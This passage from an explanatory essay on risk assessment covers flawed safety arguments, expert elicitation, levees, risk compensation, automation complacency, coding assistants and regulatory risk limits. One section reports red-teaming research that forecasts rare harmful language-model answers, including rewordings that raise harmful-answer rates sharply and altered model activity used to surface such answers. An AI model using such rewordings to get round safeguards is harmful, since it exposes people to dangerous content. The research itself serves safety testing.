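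By the end of the shuttle program, NASA had a much better model of how a shuttle could fail, and used it to estimate that each early flight had about a 1 in 10 chance of losing the shuttle. At that rate, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was only 8%. Either NASA was lucky or the later estimate is somewhat too high, but either way the managers' estimate was off by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

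Calculations can also greatly overestimate risk. Trudy Bell and Karl Esch reported in 1989 that a contractor for the Apollo program had calculated less than a 5% chance of landing a person on the Moon and bringing them back. Apollo succeeded in six of seven attempts. That experience led NASA to largely abandon such calculations, and the shuttle managers based their figure on judgment instead. A calculation might have shown that their figure was far too optimistic.

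### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

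The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The first part of the sum is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of the argument being wrong, so making the report's calculation more precise would barely change the total.

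A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They divide mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made a mistake of theory when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactive decay. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the right physics but left an important reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation mistake, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

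Physicists had calculated that the risk of a particle collider on Long Island destroying the Earth was at most 2 in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in this argument. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so people on any surviving planet would see a clean record however dangerous such collisions were, and the Earth's survival did not show that the collider was safe. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with evidence about when planets formed, and got a bound of less than one in a trillion per year.

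*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist put the chance of the much larger collider near Geneva creating a disastrous black hole at less than 1 in 10^40. The calculation may be correct, but no human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so no one should be that confident in the result.

The formula's weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what that chance is. A collider could be harmless for reasons missing from its safety report. If the chance is put at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total is only 2 in a billion. The formula therefore shows how fragile a tiny estimate is but doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

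A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million, and the total in the example falls to about 2 in a billion. But two arguments can have a common cause of failure, just like two shutdown channels. If 5% of the mistakes affect both, perhaps because both teams trusted the same measurement, the total is about 1 in 20 million. The physicists in Geneva made three arguments, and black holes would be dangerous only if all three failed. The first was that black holes should evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, they should also keep their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced some that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. The third was that even if that reasoning failed, the survival of dense old stars would rule out fast-growing black holes.

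*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to engineering. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a program fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and can say nothing about the other 1%. In the worst case, that 1% is the probability that the program fails on every use. The assessor can therefore justify only a failure probability of about 1 in 100, almost all of which comes from the 1% doubt. To justify 1 in 1,000 this way, the assessor would have to be more than 99.9% confident.

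Bishop and colleagues describe how British regulators dealt with such doubt at the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The plan required the reactor's protection software to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more heavily on a simpler backup without software. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing later supported it.

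### Asking experts for numbers

When no records exist, assessors ask experts, whose guesses may be as overconfident as those of the NASA managers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to check them. Before the real questions, each expert answers ten or more questions from the same field whose answers the assessor knows, such as the measured failure rates of certain valves. For each question, the expert gives a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance.

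The assessor scores experts on calibration, meaning that their ranges contain the true answer as often as they claim, and on how narrow those ranges are. Calibration alone isn't enough, because someone who always answered "between zero and a trillion" would nearly always be right but would tell the assessor nothing. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 questions and only 10 contain the true answer. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 100,000 tries. The assessor gives such a poorly calibrated expert little or no weight, and averages the other experts' estimates, weighted by their scores.

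Weighting experts' forecasts by performance usually beats a plain average in studies that score experts on some of the questions and test the combined forecast on the rest. But accurate answers about how often valves fail can't show that an expert also knows how often reactors melt down. Skill carries over only if the test questions are close enough to the real one, and nobody can be sure of that for an unprecedented catastrophe.

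*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used a different procedure to estimate how much AI helps criminals attack computer systems. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again in private. This lets people learn from one another without having to agree in public.

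Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they arguably should, rather than testing them on questions with known answers. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the whole group might be far from the truth, which this check could not detect.

### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

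Language models offer a kind of evidence that reactors don't. Anyone with the right access can ask a model the same question thousands of times, or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly. A test can therefore measure how likely a harmful answer was, even if the model never gave one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted failures at a larger scale than they had tested. They relied on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the largest values in a sample to predict larger ones. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

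For each question in the test, the researchers measured the probability of a harmful answer. They then used the ten questions with the highest probabilities to fit a straight line showing how the highest probability, p, grows with the number of questions. The line plots −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of questions, so each tenfold increase in questions shrinks the magnitude of log p by the same proportion.

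Suppose the worst of 100 questions typically has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. With ten times as many questions, the exponent shrinks by a third. If the pattern continues, it will be about −2.7 for the worst of 10,000 questions and −1.8 for the worst of 100,000, a chance of about 1 in 60. A company that asked each of its 1,000 test questions once would probably have seen no harmful answers.

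The researchers checked their forecasts by generating 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and using small sets of questions to predict the results for large ones. Forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, their forecasts of the worst question were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make developers feel safer than they should.

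Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence because this takes little compute. However, a model could give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key word. In 75% of cases, its forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst question would produce such an answer more than half the time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer from fewer sampled answers. The researchers asked five small open models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each once with its most likely words, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each. They then used a method called importance sampling,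 in which they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common and corrected the estimate for the alteration.

For example, if the altered model answers harmfully 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely to come from the real model, the real model's rate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 answers, the altered model would produce about 100 harmful ones, while the real model would probably produce none. On the test questions, the method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could still miss a kind of harm that the altered model rarely produces, and it depends on another AI model to identify harmful answers.

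Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Rewording one question about spreading hatred of foreigners raised the chance of a harmful answer by Phi-4, another of the models, from about one in a million to 19%. The risk measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when someone asks the same question differently. The researchers had more success with groups of questions, using the risks of 30% of their reworded questions to predict the worst risks among the other 70%.

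Like the rule of three, both methods assume that the test questions are a fair sample of future ones. Attackers and new uses can make that assumption false. The forecasts extend the trend at most about a thousandfold beyond the test, while companies answer billions of questions. Both teams mostly tested single answers from models that are now old. An agent that works for hours has many more ways to go wrong, and none of these experiments shows that the same curve would fit its failures.

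### Risk assessment for advanced AI

An event tree for AI has to cover what people do with a model, and sometimes what the model does on its own. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares this to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Engineers can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network that way. An AI system may also fail in a way the tree doesn't include.

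Wisakanto and colleagues work systematically through a model's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm. Assessors then place each harm in a broad band of likelihood and severity, for example one spanning a factor of ten, and write down their assumptions. When the evidence is thin, a band reflects the uncertainty better than an exact number, but an assessor can still choose the wrong band.

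Murray and colleagues estimated the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from each successful attack. They divided an attack into steps, estimated the chance that each step would work if the previous one had, and related these chances to a model's scores on two tests of hacking skill. They then drew random values thousands of times, as in the billing example, to get a range for the yearly damage.

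In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. But the nine human experts estimated only one scenario, and the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts for the others. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase, in some cases more than ten times as large. In the other two scenarios, AI reduced the expected damage. The researchers suspect this was partly an artifact, because the simulated experts gave narrow ranges where the original data had a long tail of large losses. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

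*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list what AI risk modeling still lacks. Most AI risk models treat their probabilities as independent, though an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack has ten steps that each succeed half the time, about 1 attack in 1,000 works. If a better AI system raises the success rate of every step to 60%, about 6 in 1,000 work. Modeling the connections between probabilities is difficult because the number of possible connections grows quickly. Five quantities have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten have 45.

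The models also cover only the scenarios someone chose to include. Jackson and colleagues warn that many models may therefore give a lower bound on total risk, whereas a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound. Nobody has been able to check these models against outcomes, as insurers check flood models against floods, because the catastrophes in them haven't happened.

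Some dangers can't be modeled as a tree of steps whose probabilities are multiplied. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses two other methods. One is to map who or what is supposed to control the system and identify instructions that would be unsafe. The other is to identify hazards that build up through ordinary variation in how people work, without any single part failing. The normalization of deviance before the *Challenger* launch was partly a hazard of this kind.

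Critics can reasonably say that numbers make such gaps harder to see. A table of probabilities looks scientific even if each entry is a guess, and a reader may remember "1 in 100,000" long after forgetting the conditions attached to it. Adding detail to the model can make this worse because it requires more guesses.

People who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide whether to take it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and that rough, disputed probabilities are normal when a decision can't wait. Numbers also make disagreements easier to locate. If one expert calls a risk "serious" and another calls it "manageable", nobody can tell whether they disagree, but if they put the chance of one step leading to failure at 5% and 50%, they know what to investigate.

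Quantifying risk is easiest to justify when the purpose is to compare safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can differ greatly on the expected damage and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. This comparison doesn't require knowing the total damage, though it can still be wrong if both models omit the same danger. Claiming that the total is tiny needs much stronger support, which nobody has yet provided for advanced AI. Until someone does, developers have better reason to use these models to choose what to fix than to declare a system safe.

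## How protection changes what people do

An event tree treats the behavior of the people around a system as fixed. The tree for the billing agent has no branch for a clerk who stops reading replies once the company installs a filter, or for a manager who is pleased enough with the filter to give the agent access to medical records as well. Either response would offset some of the filter's benefit, even though the filter would still catch the same share of wrong attachments.

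Expected harm depends on the chance of failure and on how much is exposed to it. A safeguard that halves the chance of failure therefore doesn't reduce expected harm if people respond by exposing twice as much.

### The levee effect

Suppose a river floods the low ground in a town once every 20 years on average and destroys $100 million of property each time. The expected loss is $5 million a year. A levee cuts the yearly chance of flooding to 1 in 100, which would reduce the expected loss to $1 million a year if nobody built anything new. But if the levee makes people feel safe enough to build there, and the amount of property grows to six times what it was, a flood will destroy $600 million. The expected loss is then $6 million a year, 20% more than before the levee.

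The losses also come in fewer, larger disasters. On average, the town will have one $600 million flood per century instead of five $100 million floods. The flood will probably surprise residents, because the chance of going 30 years without one rises from 21% to 74%.

The levee may have been worth building even though expected losses are higher. Each of the original houses is one-fifth as likely to flood, and the new buildings are worth something to the people who use them. The levee does harm if people build behind it because they wrongly think the ground can no longer flood, when they could have built almost as well on a hill.

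The geographer Gilbert White wrote in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), "Floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man." White warned that a flood that overtops a levee causes the maximum loss. He also thought, on evidence he called meager, that reservoirs and deepened channels might encourage enough building to raise average losses. He wrote that levees apparently caused no major changes in land use in cities, although people often trace the levee effect to him. Some communities turned levees down, partly because a levee would have reminded them of a danger they wanted to put out of mind.

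White later led a team that found that average yearly flood losses had kept rising even though the United States had spent $4 billion on flood control since 1936, according to Resources' *The rush to build below the flood marks*. That fits the levee effect, but cities were growing everywhere, so losses might have risen even without levees.

In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) used decades of American land-cover maps to compare urban growth before and after each levee was finished. Growth on the protected floodplains sped up by 62% after construction, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. If the floodplains would otherwise have sped up as much as the counties, the levees made them grow about 26% faster (1.62/1.29). At a steady rate of growth, the built-up area behind a typical levee would then never be more than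 26% larger than it would have been without one. That is far less than the fivefold increase needed to cancel the benefit of the levee in the example.

This calculation leaves out the value of what people build, and an average can obscure a few towns where building was excessive. The 26% may also be too high, because towns that expected to grow had more reason to build levees. The researchers' own paper, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, includes counties where growth slowed after a levee was built.

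The effect weakened over time and has been reversed since the late 1970s, which Ding and colleagues attribute to laws that discouraged building on floodplains. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) also reports that developers have built less housing on floodplains than expected since about 2000. Rules can also encourage building. In *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, a thesis on eight American cities, Longenecker associates levees with more residential property at risk and with the end of compulsory flood insurance. Someone who builds behind a levee may therefore be responding to a cheaper mortgage rather than a feeling of safety.

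A levee can make some people less safe even if nobody new moves in behind it. UC Davis describes a study of the Sny Island levee on the Mississippi, which prevents about $51 million of damage a year, mostly to farms. But up to a third of the homes behind it face a higher risk of damage than they would without it, because a levee failure is so violent. In the researchers' models, the levee also raises the water at Hannibal, Missouri, by up to 8 feet.

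### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had compensated so much that car safety rules saved no lives. These 1960s rules required seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the rules, used it to predict later rates, and found that the actual rates were about as high as predicted. His figures suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians were being killed.

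Peltzman's conclusion depends on an accurate forecast of how many people would have died without the rules, and such forecasts are easily off by 20%. Leon Robertson, an epidemiologist, later compared cars on the road in the same years, some built before the rules and some after. Fewer people died in the newer cars, and Robertson found no sign that those cars killed more pedestrians.

In the 1980s, a taxi company in Munich fitted antilock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard, to some of its otherwise identical cars. The company's taxis had 747 accidents in three years, and the cars with antilock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference could have been chance. Hidden sensors recorded more extreme braking in these cars. Observers who rode as passengers on 113 trips reported that drivers with antilock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to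 their lanes less accurately.

This is good evidence that the drivers changed how they drove. It is weaker evidence that the change canceled a real benefit, because nobody knows how many accidents the brakes would have prevented if the drivers had kept driving as before. In 2009 American regulators estimated that antilock brakes had reduced nonfatal crashes by 6% for cars but had almost no net effect on fatal ones.

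Studies of other equipment have found little or no compensation. A 2003 study of seat belt use across American states, by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government assumed. It found no significant sign that belts made people drive carelessly. A 2019 review of 23 studies of bicycle helmets found that 18 did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks. Three had mixed results, and the two that supported the idea came from the same laboratory.

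The safety researcher James Hedlund proposed in 2000 that people compensate for a protection by taking more risk only if they notice it, it affects them, they have something to gain from the added risk, and they are free to take it. Taxi drivers notice better brakes every time they stop hard, and they earn more by arriving sooner. Drivers don't notice a collapsible steering column until they crash. Landowners can easily see a levee, and they can make a lot of money by building behind it, at least where the law lets them.

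Compensation can be reasonable. If a driver with better brakes goes faster and runs the same risk as before, he has turned the extra safety into saved time, which he may prefer. It becomes a problem when he overestimates the brakes, or when a pedestrian bears the extra risk.

Some newer safety devices help even if drivers compensate by taking more risks. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the Highway Loss Data Institute found significantly fewer insurance claims for cars with features such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention. The claims already include the effect of any change in how people drove because of these features, although people who buy well-equipped cars may also drive more carefully.

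### Why attention fades

Automatic emergency braking activates only after the driver has made a mistake. Partial driving automation steers and controls speed continuously, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when the automation fails. People are bad at this kind of watching, and they get worse as failures become rarer.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people fly a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 80% when its reliability kept changing. The difference appeared only when people had other tasks to do, so the steady system probably led them to shift their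 attention to those tasks. Psychologists call this automation complacency. It can be a sensible way to divide attention as long as the system works.

Suppose the billing agent attaches a wrong record to 1 reply in 1,000, and a clerk who checks 200 replies a day catches 90% of the mistakes. The clerk sees a mistake about once a week, and 1 reply in 10,000 leaks a record. The company then cuts the agent's error rate to 1 in 10,000. The clerk sees a mistake about once every ten weeks, loses interest, and catches only 20% of the mistakes. The leak rate falls to 0.8 in 10,000, so a tenfold improvement in the agent has prevented only a fifth of the leaks.

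The clerk would also get out of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the routine work that keeps people's skills up, but leaves them the hardest job, which is to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 that there was little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. BMWs with the feature did not crash significantly less often than BMWs with only lane departure prevention. Nissan Rogues with it crashed less often on highways, but they also crashed less often on slow roads, where drivers would seldom have switched it on, so something else about those cars or their owners may explain the difference.

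The feature may add little to automatic braking, so these results don't show that complacency canceled a benefit. But complacency plays a part in some crashes. When American regulators closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, they described many crashes in which an attentive driver would have had time to see the hazard. Because the investigation started from crashes, it couldn't determine how many others Autopilot prevented. Evidence on fully driverless cars doesn't show whether complacency cancels a benefit either, because those cars don't rely on a passenger to pay attention.

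### Coding assistants and overconfidence

Programmers who use AI to write code also have to watch for rare mistakes, many of which don't stop the program from working. In the best-known experiment on the subject, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave five programming tasks to 47 people, mostly students. Of these, 33 could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, a model now long obsolete.

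In a task that involved adding a name to a database, 36% of people with the assistant wrote code that would let an attacker insert commands, compared with 7% of those without it. In an encryption task, 21% of people with the assistant wrote a correct and secure solution, compared with 43% of those without it. On every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their code was secure. Among those with the assistant, people who trusted it less tended to write more secure code.

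The evidence was weaker than its reputation. Only 14 people worked without the assistant, and a task in C gave mixed results. When the researchers pooled all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Two larger or more realistic experiments from 2026 did not find that AI made code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers, mostly freelancers, build part of a website with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Working solutions averaged 1.81 out of 5 for security without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version, but the differences were not statistically significant. About 40% of the developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 19% of those with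 it. Around 95% of both groups left the site open to forged requests from other websites. All three groups rated their own code's security between 5.2 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied 44 professionals who each did one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. Nobody wrote fully secure code in either task, although the researchers had told them that security would count. Participants said their code was insecure for 3 of the 44 solutions written with Copilot and 8 of the 44 written without it, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

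The later experiments confirm that programmers are overconfident, but they were overconfident without AI too. Copilot may still have increased the danger, mainly by increasing how much is exposed, as with the town behind the levee. On the harder task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. All the working programs had security flaws, so Copilot doubled the number of flawed programs that someone could put to use.

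When Mousavi and colleagues went back to the saved conversations and told Copilot to improve the code according to good security practice, it fixed 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings, but only 42% of the missing checks on a server's identity. Only 2 of the 44 professionals had deliberately raised security in their own requests. That matters because, according to *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), AI assistants leave out security measures unless someone explicitly asks for them. The study drew on interviews with 15 professional engineers and observations of them coding with AI.

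People also overrate their work with AI in other fields. In an experiment described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), AI raised people's scores on questions from the American law school admission test by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

The tools in these experiments mostly suggested code. Current agents also run commands and install software, and their users decide which actions to approve. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Anthropic's Claude Code let it act without asking more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. They may be watching for signs of trouble instead of approving each step, so counting approvals would be a poor way to measure their attention.

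Nobody has yet shown how much an AI's reassurance lowers people's guard against attackers. In *The Mirage of Safety*, Abouzahra (2026) proposes experiments on this but has no results so far. One would test whether people check suspicious messages less carefully after an AI has interpreted them. Abouzahra also suggests adding deliberate "friction" to make people stop and think.

### Watching the people as well as the safeguard

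Before installing a safeguard, an assessor can list the behaviors that might undo its protection and start measuring them. For a levee, this could be the number of building permits on the floodplain. For the billing agent's filter, it could be how long clerks spend on each reply and how many attachments they open. Comparing measurements from before and after is not enough, because Ding and colleagues found that growth sped up in the surrounding counties too. The company could give the filter to a random half of its clerks and compare them with the rest. It should keep measuring for months, since people may take time to notice the protection and rely on it.

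The assessor should measure the harm itself as well as how well the safeguard performs. Suppose the filter stops 90% of wrong attachments, and the company responds by giving the agent five times as much work. Leaks then fall by only half. The assessor also has to count harm to people outside the system, such as pedestrians or the residents of Hannibal, who may bear a risk that the protected group has shed. If the harm is too rare to count, the assessor has to measure changes in behavior, such as speed or time spent checking, and estimate their effect on the harm.

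Operators stay alert if they regularly have something to find. Many airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine, then tell the screener that the image was a test. The company could do the same by planting two wrong attachments a day among a clerk's 200 replies. After 30 working days it would have 60 results. If the clerk had caught only 30, the company would know that its human check stops about half of such mistakes. The planted mistakes have to look like real ones, and the software must remove any that the clerk misses before the reply goes out.

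An operator who has to take over after finding a mistake also needs to be able to do the work. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried that constant use of the autopilot was eroding their skills. A company that expects its clerks to handle the billing email when the agent breaks down could have them practice one morning a month, while the agent still works and they have time to remember how.

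## Deciding how much remaining risk to accept

Once the company has estimated how often its billing agent leaks records, and allowed for clerks who are less careful because there is a filter, somebody has to decide whether to keep using the agent. A risk is tolerable if the people entitled to decide accept it in return for a benefit. The usual tools for this decision work fairly well for harms that happen often enough to count, but badly for catastrophes that may happen once or never.

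### Risk registers and matrices

Most organizations start with a risk register, which lists what might go wrong and who is responsible for each risk. They then place each risk in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and deal with those in the worst boxes first. According to *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011), people find matrices easy and intuitive, and often defend them as the only approach available.

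In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. One reason is that each box covers a wide range. If the most severe column is "ten or more deaths", an accident that kills 10 people once in 200 years shares a box with one that kills 10,000 just as often.

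A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company calls a hazard likely if its yearly chance is above 50%, and severe if it would cost more than $500,000. It rates a hazard high if it is both likely and severe, medium if it is only one of these, and low if it is neither.

| Hazard | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected yearly loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing errors | 65% | $100,000 | $65,000 | Medium |
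| Server failure | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| Warehouse fire | 10% | $650,000 | $65,000 | Medium |

The server failure costs more than twice as much on average as either of the others, but the company would deal with it last. Cox found that matrices can do worse than chance when the frequent hazards are mild and the severe ones are rare. This is normal in a well-run organization, because it has already dealt with most hazards that were both frequent and severe.

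Two people can also rate the same risk differently. If a leak usually exposes one record but could expose a million, its severity rating depends on which outcome the assessor has in mind. A manager can also make a serious risk look minor by splitting it into ten entries. A risk matrix may help people decide what to discuss in a meeting, but it is a poor way to decide where to spend money.

### Expected loss

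Ranking the risks by expected loss, which is each loss multiplied by its probability, would have put the server failure first. This is the right basis for many decisions, but very different dangers can have the same expected loss.

A railway that kills one person every year has the same average death toll as a chemical plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people. Over 30 years, the railway kills 30 people, while the plant has a 99.7% chance (0.9999^30) of killing nobody. The plant will therefore almost certainly look much safer to anyone who compares their records.

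The railway's managers have a death to investigate every year, and after a repair they can see whether the deaths stop. The plant's managers can learn only from near misses. By the rule of three, 30 years without a disaster is consistent with a yearly chance of almost 1 in 10, or an average of nearly 1,000 deaths a year. Any estimate of the plant's expected loss therefore depends entirely on a model of how the plant could fail, and if the model's probability of disaster is ten times too low, the estimate will be too.

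The averages also don't show whether a company could compensate the victims' families. A railway can pay one family a year out of its income, but few companies could pay 10,000 families at once.

### Limits on the risk to one person

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has published limits on how much risk anyone should bear. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for a benefit but keep it under review and reduce it when they can. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

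The figures below are from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001.

| Yearly chance of death for one person | HSE's view |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, except for exceptional reasons |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Less than 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

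For comparison, a person's yearly chance of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100, averaged over a lifetime. HSE calls its figures guidelines and says the upper limits rarely matter because most industries do much better. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a paper by the engineers Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, argues that companies misuse these figures.

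The average risk can be well within the limits while some people are in much more danger. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, which is broadly acceptable by HSE's figures. But tenants whose landlords skipped cheap safety checks faced a greater risk.

Limits of this kind also don't account for how many people would die at once. If the railway and the chemical plant each endanger 10,000 people, each of those people faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from either one, which is the limit for the public. If the plant's disaster would instead kill 10,000 people at random out of 10 million, each person's yearly risk would be 1 in 10 million, well inside the broadly acceptable range. A technology with a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing everyone on Earth would be at the edge of that range, even though it would kill about 8,000 people a year on average.

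### Curves of frequency against deaths

Regulators use F-N curves to assess the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. These curves plot F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. HSE proposes one fixed point, at which the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

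That figure comes from a political decision about industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

A regulator has to draw a line through the point to get limits for other numbers of deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, assumed a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales. An accident that kills ten times as many people must then be ten times rarer, and the limit for N or more deaths is 0.01/N a year. For 10,000 or more deaths, the limit is 1 in a million a year, which the plant exceeds a hundredfold. For one or more deaths, it is 1 in 100 a year, which the railway also exceeds a hundredfold.

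A slope of −1 therefore treats the railway and the plant alike. Dutch regulators have used a slope of −2, which is much stricter about large accidents. If HSE's line had that slope, the railway would exceed its limit by a factor of 2 and the plant by a factor of 20,000. The withdrawn guidance mentioned research that questioned giving large accidents extra weight, and favoured using the expected number of deaths. Measurement can't settle which slope to use, because the slope expresses how much worse people think it is for many to die at once.

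F-N curves have two more problems with rare catastrophes. The part of the curve for the largest accidents comes from models, because there are no records of such accidents, and the limit applies to one site at a time. If 1,000 sites each just met HSE's limit, an accident that killed 50 or more people would happen about once every five years. Those sites would tend to fail separately, whereas thousands of companies may use the same AI model and all encounter its flaw on the same day.

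### As low as reasonably practicable

A company that meets the limits must still reduce its risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under a 1949 British court decision, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a company can refuse a practicable precaution only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The withdrawn guidance turned this into the questions of what more the company can do and why it hasn't done it.

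Neither the courts nor HSE has a formula for gross disproportion. According to HSE, its nuclear inspectors started from rules of thumb in which a precaution could cost up to three times its benefit for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones.

Suppose a fuel depot has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of a fire that kills 100 people, and a second wall around the tanks would reduce it to 1 in 200,000. Over 25 years, the wall would prevent an average of 0.11 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the wall is worth £225,000. If the company must spend up to ten times that value, it must build the wall if it costs up to £2.25 million.

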